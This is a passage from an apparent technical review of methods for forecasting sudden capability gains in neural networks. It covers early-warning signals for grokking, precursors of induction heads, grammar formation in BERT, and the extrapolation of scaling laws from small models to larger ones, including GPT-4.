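The most useful negative runs come from an earlier paper, Xu's (2026) *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, which trained networks on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. All 12 runs on four of the operations grokked, and the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. Runs on the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never exceeded 78%. These six runs used the same settings as the others, so a developer could not have predicted their failure from the settings.

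In these runs the defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold rise the alarm rule requires. If it also passed 20, the rule gave a false alarm in all six runs. The defect rose by a factor of at least 513 in the runs that grokked, compared with at most 47 in these. But Xu notes that the early curves overlap, so this difference shows only in hindsight, and concludes that the rise is necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

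Judged by the alarm rule, even the claim that a rise in the defect is necessary for grokking has exceptions. One SCAN run grokked without an alarm. Xu also ran the modular-arithmetic experiments at six learning rates, giving 72 runs on the four operations that grok, but only 43 of these had a detectable alarm and could be included in the fit. At the highest learning rates, the models grokked within 1,000 steps, and the defect rose at about the same time as the accuracy.

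For SCAN and Dyck, Xu compared the runs that grokked with six runs without weight decay and reported no false positives. This means that none of the six grokked; the paper does not count how many of them raised an alarm. The six are also easy negative cases, because a developer knows before training whether weight decay is on.

Xu tracked the gap between the second- and third-strongest directions in the network's recent parameter changes. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, but in only 1 of 12 matched runs without it. Xu computes the shrinkage by comparing the gap's peak with its value at the step of grokking, so this test can't yet be applied during a run.

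### A measured false-alarm rate

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports lead time and false alarms together. Its signal, the reconstruction residual, is large when a network's answers change in a way that does not fit a simple trend.

They choose 100 training examples and, every two steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each correct answer. They summarise these 100 values by 19 quantiles, the values below which 5%, 10%, ..., 95% of them lie. They then divide the run into windows of 500 steps and, in each window, fit a linear rule that predicts the next set of quantiles from the preceding ones. They use this rule to reconstruct the whole window. The residual is the size of the reconstruction error relative to the size of the data.

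The alarm fires when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues tested this on modular addition with new random seeds, in 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. They left out runs with strong weight decay, which generalised early.

The residual ranked whole runs well. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run, was about 0.93, or 56 of the 60 possible pairs. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1, because there were so few runs.

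As an alarm with a fixed threshold, it did much worse:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The chosen rule (middle row) gave more false alarms than true ones. The 95% interval for its median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps, counting only alarms that came before grokking. When Wang and colleagues include late alarms, the median falls to 574 steps and the interval extends to 226 steps after grokking. The actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

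The same rule raised no alarms on the same task with another set of seeds, which produced 5 grokking runs and 11 others, so a threshold that looks reasonable on one set of seeds may be useless on another. The residual can also peak too late. In runs with moderate weight decay, it peaked at step 4,374 on average, about 1,000 steps after the average onset of grokking, so only the early part of its rise can serve as a warning.

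The overall size of the network's parameters, a much simpler measurement, was better at identifying which runs would grok, with an AUROC of 0.98 on a pool of 22 runs. The residual scored 0.41, worse than guessing, when Wang and colleagues ranked runs by its highest value, though they caution that this scoring method differs from the one behind the figure of 0.93. Parameter size did not help with timing. Wang and colleagues set a threshold for each signal on one set of seeds, aiming for false alarms in half of the negative runs, and applied it to another set. The residual then detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, and parameter size detected none.

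### Forecasting the date from spectral entropy

Only the signal of Truong and colleagues comes with a formula for the number of steps left. It measures how widely a network spreads its internal activity. For 512 fixed training examples, they record the activity in the last layer before the output, which is 128 numbers per example. They then calculate how much it varies along each of 128 independent directions. If p_k is the share of the total variation along direction k, and d is the number of directions, the normalised spectral entropy is:

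H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k / ln d

H is 1 when the variation is equal in all directions and 0 when it all lies along one direction. If there are four directions and the variation is split equally between two of them, H is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5.

In the addition runs, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609, on average, when the models grokked. The forecasting formula uses the distance still to go:

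steps remaining = 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula gives about 4,700 steps remaining at an entropy of 0.70 and about 1,300 at 0.65. The 95% interval for a single run extends roughly 6,000 steps either way, which is more than either forecast. The formula accounts for 54% of the variation in the time remaining.

Truong and colleagues also give an average error of 3% to 4%, but they measure it one step before grokking, when a forecast that grokking was happening now would have been almost exactly right. They count their average warning of 12,370 steps from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking time, but nobody could have known during the run that this forecast was accurate.

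The entropy threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so some models must grok before their entropy falls that low. In a repeat of the experiment, three of five did. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that entropy crossed the threshold before grokking in all ten original runs. The paper measures its stated lead of 1,020 steps from a different signal, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps, which did come before grokking in all ten runs.

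The formula is based on those ten addition runs. Truong and colleagues also measured the threshold in five runs each of addition, multiplication and subtraction, and found 0.605, 0.589 and 0.589. Multiplication and subtraction also have the same average grokking step, 21,560, an odd coincidence for separate runs. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, ten runs gave a threshold of 0.655, and the sharp drop in entropy came before grokking in only five of them. When those models grokked, the addition formula would still have forecast about 1,500 more steps, on a task where grokking took 4,380 steps on average.

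There is little evidence from runs that did not generalise. A simpler network without attention memorised its training pairs, and its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it had not generalised after 80,000 steps. However, when Truong and colleagues kept the entropy high by mixing the internal activity of different examples, grokking came about 5,000 steps later. In a larger version of that experiment, 2 of 30 models never grokked, and their entropy never crossed the threshold.

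### The signals compared

The table lists the 2026 signals that have a defined alarm. Howe's test, on 466 grokking runs, is far larger than any test in the table.

| Signal and task | What must be known or set beforehand | Runs that grokked | Negative runs | Lead time, in steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect, modular arithmetic | Two thresholds; baseline from the run's first three measurements | 12 | 6 with the same settings | 600–1,600 | Unknown; the defect rose 30–50 times |
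| Commutator defect, SCAN | The same | 12, one without an alarm | 3 without weight decay, 1 other | 800–112,000 | Unknown |
| Commutator defect, Dyck | The same | 15 | 3 without weight decay, 1 other | 200–65,000 | Unknown |
| Reconstruction residual, addition, new seeds | 100 fixed examples; a threshold relative to the run's own baseline | 5, one without an early alarm | 12 | Median 1,068 | 6 of 12 |
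| Reconstruction residual, addition, other seeds | The same | 5, none with an alarm | 11 | None | 0 of 11 |
| Spectral entropy, addition | 512 fixed examples; for a forecast, the entropy at grokking in earlier runs on the same task | 10 | 1, with a different type of network | Mean 1,020, from the sharp drop | The entropy fell below the threshold in that run |

### Signals that did not carry over

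The defect's alarm rule worked with the same two thresholds on all three kinds of task, while the timing or threshold of several other signals varied between tasks.

The clearest failure as a warning sign is the concentration of weight changes in one direction. Xu tracked how far the attention parameters had moved since the start of training, and what share of that movement's variation lay along a single line. In a Dyck run, this share peaked at step 600 and then declined. The model met the 98% criterion for grokking 2,300 steps after the peak, but it met the 95% criterion at step 600, which leaves no lead. The share also declined before grokking in modular arithmetic. On SCAN, it kept rising during and after grokking, so waiting for a decline would have given no warning.

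The order also varied for a related change, in which one direction came to dominate the attention parameters. This happened shortly before grokking in modular arithmetic but after it on SCAN and Dyck. Xu attributes the later change to weight decay acting on a model that could already generalise.

The residual's alarm also fired on modular multiplication, but with less notice than on addition. Wang and colleagues report failures on addition when they changed the modulus or the share of pairs used for training. When they used the network's raw scores instead of log probabilities, every alarm came after grokking had begun.

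## Do changes inside a language model come before a new capability?

The signals tested on grokking mostly track general properties of a network, such as the curvature of its loss. For one ability of language models, copying from earlier text, researchers know which components perform the copying and which of them forms first. A developer can monitor that first component to forecast when copying will begin.

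### How two attention heads copy from context

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input, and each layer updates these lists. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it gives that token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight.

Copying takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, with each word counting as one token. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the process into five steps:

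1. At each token, a previous-token head in the first layer gives most of its weight to the token just before.
2. The head copies that token's identity forward, so the list for "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
3. An induction head in the second layer reads the lists. It takes a query from the current token, "Mrs", and a key from each earlier token, which holds the record of what came before that token.
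4. The query matches the key for "Dursley", so "Dursley" gets most of the weight.
5. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which makes it more likely as the next word.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for it by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight that a head gives, during the repeat, to the token that came next the first time. It is close to 1 for a strong induction head and close to 0 for most other heads.

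The two heads depend on each other. An induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head has recorded what came before each token. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* groups the five steps into three interacting parts and attributes the sudden change to their interaction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the problem further, to a minimal model described by 19 numbers. Three of these numbers grow large during training and together make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed slightly sooner.

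### What happened when induction heads formed

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each model gained from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference was less than 0.15 before the window in which induction heads formed, about 0.4 just after it, and stayed near that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th token, on a geometric average.

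In a passage from a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Both changes would be expected if the models were copying earlier text.

Models with one layer never formed induction heads and gained little from context. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could directly use information about the previous token. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all the benefit from context.

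The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues could not run the removal test on their largest models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each. They also suggest that models may gain a general ability at this point to combine the work of different layers, in which case induction heads would be one of several results.

An induction head is a poor early warning of copying because it appears at almost the same time as the ability to copy. A useful warning has to come from the previous-token head or from something known before training starts.

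### Forecasting the date from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast the date before training begins. They varied the batch size B (the number of text sequences in each training step) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). The step U at which induction heads begin to form fits this formula:

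U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%, because each step uses twice as much text.

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, although Aoyama and colleagues trained only models of up to 350 million themselves and used public Pythia checkpoints for the larger ones. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across settings from about 500 tokens per step to 2 million. The researchers repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds and got similar timings.

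Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated training data in which they controlled how often a token recurred within a sequence (the frequency, f) and how often the token after it was also the same as before (the reliability, r). Across 60 models, the boundary between forming induction heads and not forming them lay near r = 0.156 · f^(−0.378). If 10% of tokens are recurrences, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time. Induction heads never formed at a reliability of 10%, however often tokens recurred.

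This kind of forecast gives the most notice possible, since a developer can make it before paying for the run. But it relies on a formula fitted to many earlier runs that gained the same ability, and it predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings. The direction of an effect can also change with the task. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts made induction heads form earlier, while Zucchet and colleagues found that they caused a delay on an artificial recall task, where a longer context mainly makes the right item harder to find.

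### Thirty models that differ only in their random seed

Howe used his 30 small models to forecast the differences between runs that the formula leaves out. The models were two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before and some sequences repeated. The distance between repeats varied, so the models could not succeed by always copying from a fixed number of tokens back, as an earlier design had allowed.

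The event occurred when the model had an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random sequences in two consecutive tests. Nats are the unit of loss when loss is calculated as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. An advantage of 2 nats makes that probability about 7.4 times as high. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

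The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event. The rank correlation was 0.977, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.995. The loss threshold that matched this correlation had a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired 25 steps after the event.

The timing of the models' first small improvements at copying had almost no correlation with the date of the event (−0.03), so it did not help with the forecast. In these runs the useful information came from the attention head, and more sensitive tests of the models' answers would not have replaced it.

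Howe also tested for false alarms by training 15 models that should not have learned to copy. Ten trained on the same language without repeated sequences, so copying would not have helped them. The other five had only one layer and could not form an induction head. There were no alarms in any of the 15 runs. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms, but its score never rose above 0.061 in the ten runs without repeated sequences.

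### Blind tests

Howe also used the alarm to forecast when the event would happen. He measured the gap between alarm and event in 15 of the 30 runs, then set an interval, typically 300 steps wide, that should contain 90% of events. It contained all the events in the other 15 runs. Events across all 30 runs were spread over 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrowed the timing considerably.

He then applied the rule to new runs without changing it further, predicting that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. One test used wider models that saw fewer repetitions. Another used a new language of the same type. The table includes these tests and two later ones.

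| Test | Events inside the predicted interval | Median lead, in steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, remaining seeds | 15 of 15 | 975, over all 30 seeds | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |
| Language built to cause false alarms, previous-token score alone | Not given | Not given | 10 of 10 |
| The same language, two signals together | Not given | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
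| New learning rate, proportional rule | 5 of 5 | Not given | None |

### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe designed a language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so that a previous-token head would help a model even if it could never copy. He blocked copying in ten runs, and the alarm still went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

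To fix this, he required both signals in the same test, the previous-token score and an early, partial improvement at copying. The partial improvement also gave false alarms in 2 of 10 runs when he used it alone. Together, the signals gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked the ten successful runs in the right order. With only ten blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%, the upper end of the 95% interval.

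The repair depends on knowing how the ability works. Howe knew what else a previous-token head could do, so he could design a language that exposed the weakness and choose a second signal to compensate. With a less familiar component, researchers might not think of the other use until that use had caused false alarms in a real training run.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The gap of about 975 steps does not hold for all training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, made it 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The proportion was much steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, with a range from 73.9% to 89.8%, so Howe proposed a new rule:

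event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

This is better evidence than the power law for the commutator defect, because an alarm that always went off at the same step could have produced that power law. Such an alarm could not have stayed near the same proportion in these runs, where the timing of the event varied threefold.

Howe found the proportion after looking at the data, so he tested it on five new runs at another learning rate. He predicted that the event would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it did in all five. But this range is wide enough to include all 80 earlier runs. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window of 1,375 steps, from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That is not much narrower than the 1,750 steps over which the events were spread at the original settings. The proportional rule applies to more settings than the fixed delay but gives a much less precise date.

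The warning time could also be short in a large model. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through a large training run. If such a run lasted 90 days and Howe's proportion held, the warning would come three to seven hours before the heads formed.

### Failures on 466 grokking runs

Howe had developed his scoring method on grokking, using transformers that learned modular arithmetic and simple networks that classified handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the grokking delay. It raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure.

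It failed when he changed the training, for example by holding the overall size of the parameters fixed. The change disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms low. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of notice, but it was prone to false alarms in other experiments. Adding a condition on parameter size, with limits from earlier research, gave 12,400 steps of notice.

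On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%. Some runs learned most of the right structure but could not generalise, and they showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising. Thresholds fitted to one task, arithmetic or digits, did not work on the other.

Another signal, which needed no labelled answers, at first gave 34,200 training steps of warning. But it raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training. A developer who adjusts a run while monitoring it could also mistake the effects of those adjustments for signs of a new capability.

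Howe's study is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from two-layer models, one ability and artificial languages. He recorded his predictions before collecting the data, but in his own public code repository rather than an independent registry. He also reports the predictions that failed, including one about the negative runs without repetition.

### Public checkpoints of larger models

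Howe looked for the same order of events in models trained by other groups. Pythia's checkpoint at 1.07 billion tokens already had a previous-token score of 0.37, roughly ten times the starting level, but a copying advantage of only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats. In four of the five Pythia runs, the previous-token score also gave an earlier alarm than the best loss threshold.

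The order was the same in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the older one, the previous-token score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, and copying passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not copy at all, and it could copy by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. The jump could have come at any point between those two checkpoints, so they show the order but give little information about the lead time.

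Aoyama and colleagues' formula fits the dates for Pythia better than those for OLMo. Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula predicts the first rise in attention at about 820 million tokens, which is somewhat too early. The older OLMo used about 4 million tokens per step, so the formula predicts the rise at about 1.3 billion, but Howe found copying still below his threshold at 8 billion. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out because they thought the change probably came before its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. Howe's event requires strong copying, not just a first rise in attention, but in Pythia both happened between the same two checkpoints. The formula may not hold for OLMo, or the test of copying may work differently there.

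Public checkpoints usually cover only one run for each combination of settings, so they can't show whether the alarm would distinguish a fast run from a slow one. They did reveal that a capability can fade, since the smallest Pythia model's induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training.

### Grammar in BERT

Grammar provides a second example of an internal change that precedes an ability. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023). During training, some of its attention heads start to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured how often these links matched a standard grammatical analysis. They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence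 a higher probability.

In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The grammatical links appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb in the second part of the drop. This order makes sense if the model uses the links to judge sentences. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues switched to continuous metrics.

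Chen and colleagues then tested the connection by penalising attention between grammatically related words. The links failed to form and the jump in BLiMP accuracy disappeared. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67%, compared with 74% for ordinary ones. Guessing gives 50%, so the penalised models had still learned a good deal of grammar without the links. The researchers acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of that grammar. A warning system based on the links would miss an ability that developed in one of those ways.

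The strength of the links was also a poor guide to a model's ability, since the two did not correlate across models with different seeds. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the links during training, BLiMP accuracy was again 74%, but the overall loss was much worse.

The method used to date the changes would be hard to use while a model is still training. It finds the sharpest bend in a curve by comparing the slopes before and after each point, measured over a window such as 5,000 steps. With that window, a developer would have to wait 5,000 steps to measure the second slope, and half of the drop would be over by then. A sharper bend might also appear later, which would change the date the method gives.

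### When nobody knows the precursor

A developer can use an alarm like Howe's only if they know which component to watch, and nobody knows this for most capabilities of concern, such as finding software vulnerabilities or planning a cyberattack. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) lists mechanisms that researchers have worked out for narrow skills, such as detecting repeated sequences or identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and describes finding them as labour-intensive.

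Induction heads are an unusually easy case. Copying follows a simple rule, two heads can carry it out, and random text gives a clean test. Even so, Olsson and colleagues could work out the mechanism from the parameters only in small models without MLP layers, which in an ordinary transformer process each token separately between the attention layers. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

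Researchers usually derive a precursor from a finished mechanism, so they also need a model that already has the capability. If the capability first appears in the largest model anyone has trained, they can use the precursor as a warning for later models but not for that one. Small models can help only if they learn the same capability by the same mechanism.

Howe says two of the main obstacles to using his method on frontier models are the lack of known precursors and the lack of negative runs at that scale. He suggests creating negative runs by removing the training data that a capability requires. This is simple when the data consist of repeated sequences, but for a broad skill such as programming, the developer would first have to decide which of trillions of tokens contribute to it.

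### Looking for any internal change

Some researchers therefore look for changes in the network without specifying a mechanism in advance. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways there are to change a model's parameters slightly without making its loss much worse.

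Take a point w* where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a second geometric quantity, which equals 1 in simple cases. For a model with one parameter and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2·ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, the volume is 2·ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. When the coefficient is lower, more changes to the parameters leave the loss nearly the same, and researchers often interpret this as a simpler model.

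Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a network with millions of parameters. Hoogland and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the parameters, keeping them close to their current values, and measure how much the loss increases on average. A larger increase gives a higher estimate. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training has not reached, but their estimates were stable throughout.

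They applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Plateaus in the curve of the coefficient divided training into five stages:

| Steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows another |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model learned to use context |
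| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Previous-token heads again came before induction heads. An even earlier sign appeared between steps 900 and 6,500, when the heads that would later do the copying began to exchange information. Neither the model's answers nor its attention patterns had measurably changed yet. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already seen what those heads became.

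Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to interpret training after it had ended, by smoothing the coefficient's curve and marking where its slope was close to zero. In a live run, a developer could confirm a plateau only after the curve had begun to move again. The researchers set no alarm threshold and had no runs without a sudden gain for comparison, so the method has no measured lead time or false-alarm rate.

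The coefficient also moved in both directions. It fell while previous-token heads were forming, so an alarm triggered only by increases would have missed that stage. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to be detectable this way, and they caution that other models may develop differently. Even with a reliable alarm of this kind, a developer could detect that something in the model was changing but not identify the capability.

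### Tracking features across checkpoints

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) plots tokens on a two-dimensional map at successive points in a small model's training. As the induction circuit forms, the map thickens in one direction and the tokens that continue a repeated pattern separate from the rest. A person can see this change without choosing an attention head to watch, but still has to work out what the new shape means.

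A more detailed approach breaks a model's activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a plural noun. Researchers can track features over training with a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one list of features shared by several checkpoints and estimates how strong each feature is at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this method to Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. It uses 16,384 features for each model and compares their development with performance on grammar tests. Because the tests determine which features count as relevant, the method works best for abilities that researchers already know how to measure.

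*Learning to Read Out* (2026) extends such tracking to a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. It examines the unembedding, the final set of parameters, which turns a model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. In Pythia's models, many features that had peaked early faded between steps 512 and 1,600. That period includes the jump in copying between steps 512 and 1,000, so these changes are more likely to accompany the jump than to give advance warning of it.

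The features a crosscoder finds also depend on which checkpoints it is trained on. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features appeared early and then faded. When the researchers trained a new crosscoder for the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, the share dropped to 0.02%. The original features still gave 25.4% when the researchers counted only from step 256 onwards, so the drop did not come simply from cutting off the early part of the curves.

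A developer partway through a training run has the opposite gap, with early checkpoints but no later ones. *Learning to Read Out* did not test this case, but its result makes it doubtful that a crosscoder trained halfway through would find the same features as one trained at the end. To use a growing feature as a warning, the developer would need to show that the halfway crosscoder finds it, and that it grows in runs that later gain the capability but not in runs that never do.

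## How well do trends from smaller models predict larger ones?

Developers can forecast a larger model's test scores before its expensive training run begins by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, even if they do not know which internal component to watch.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Forecasters usually predict a larger model's loss first, then use that to predict its accuracy, because loss follows a simpler trend than accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to predict the scores of two OLMo-2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

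The first step predicts the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answer to a test question divided by the answer's length in bytes. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the formula is:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the small models. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of text grows. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the amount of text become. Training takes roughly 6·N·D operations, so when a developer increases N and D together in the best proportion, the loss above E falls as a power law in compute.

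The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the score from random guessing, a is the difference between that and the best possible score, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets the steepness. Accuracy rises as loss falls, so k is negative.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted both formulas to 16 small models, which combined four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four lengths of training. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models. Across eight tests, the predicted accuracy was off by about 4 percentage points on average, and on four of the tests it was within 2 points for both large models. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training data gave an average error of more than 30 points.

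They also used a scoring method that suits small models, taking the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of asking it to choose a letter from a list of options. Models can't reliably choose by letter until they have several billion parameters, so letter-based scores from the 16 small models would have been of little use for predicting how the large ones perform.

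### Which step causes the error

The size of each step's error depends on the test. These are the relative errors for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Error in predicted loss | Error in predicted accuracy, after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| ARC Challenge | 9.4% | 17.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5% | 4.7% |

Averaged over the eight tests, the first step, forecasting loss, had a relative error of 6.6%, against 3.5% for the second step, forecasting accuracy, when it started from the true loss. But on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, nearly all the error came from the second step. On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast was poor but the accuracy forecast was fairly good.

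The second step causes most of the forecast error when the small models are still on the flat part of the curve. Suppose guessing scores 25%, the best possible score is 100%, and two candidate curves have k = −10, L₀ = 0.8 and k = −6, L₀ = 0.53. At any loss above 1.2, the curves differ by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little for a 1,000-question test to detect. At a loss of 0.8, the first curve gives 62.5% and the second about 37%. A developer whose small models all have losses above 1.2 can't tell which curve is right, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

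Errors from the first step grow on the steep part of the curve. With the first curve, a 5% error in a predicted loss of 0.8 changes the predicted accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a 5% error at a loss of 1.2.

The second step also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. Bhagia and colleagues found that the more a test's loss fluctuated over a small model's last ten checkpoints, the worse the accuracy forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be (correlation 0.82). Their main set of eight tests excluded two especially noisy ones. On one of these, Winogrande, the second step was off by 23.7% even when given the true loss.

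Long extrapolations also make the first step less reliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fitted a scaling law to separate samples of 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged far from it, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed widely.

Two curves can nearly match across small training runs and still predict different losses for a much larger one. For example, consider two invented loss curves, 1.8 + 1.2·C^(−0.15) and 1.5 + 1.5·C^(−0.11), where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run. They never differ by more than 0.015 between C = 1 and C = 100, but at C = 1,000,000 they give losses of 1.95 and 1.83.

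Small models need careful tuning before they show a trend. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found a law that predicted the loss of a model eight times larger than any used to fit it. They also warn that loss is a guide to capability only while the training data stay the same. The second step is therefore unreliable if a developer improves the data between the small models and the large one.

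### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The best-known forecast from small models is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted L(C) = a·C^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss matched closely.

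OpenAI also predicted performance on HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes short computer programs. The pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI skipped the loss and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−mean[ln(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

Suppose this average is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 13.5%. If k is 0.2, a thousand times more compute divides the average by four, and the typical pass rate rises to about 61%.

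OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended, using only information available before training started. The small models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI published a chart for. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

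This is strong evidence that some capabilities are predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute, because OpenAI recorded the forecast in advance. But the method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, and a sudden gain would be most likely among the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the usual benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time, this measure gives a typical pass rate of 10%, while the usual score is about 50%. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute.

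### Trends that reverse

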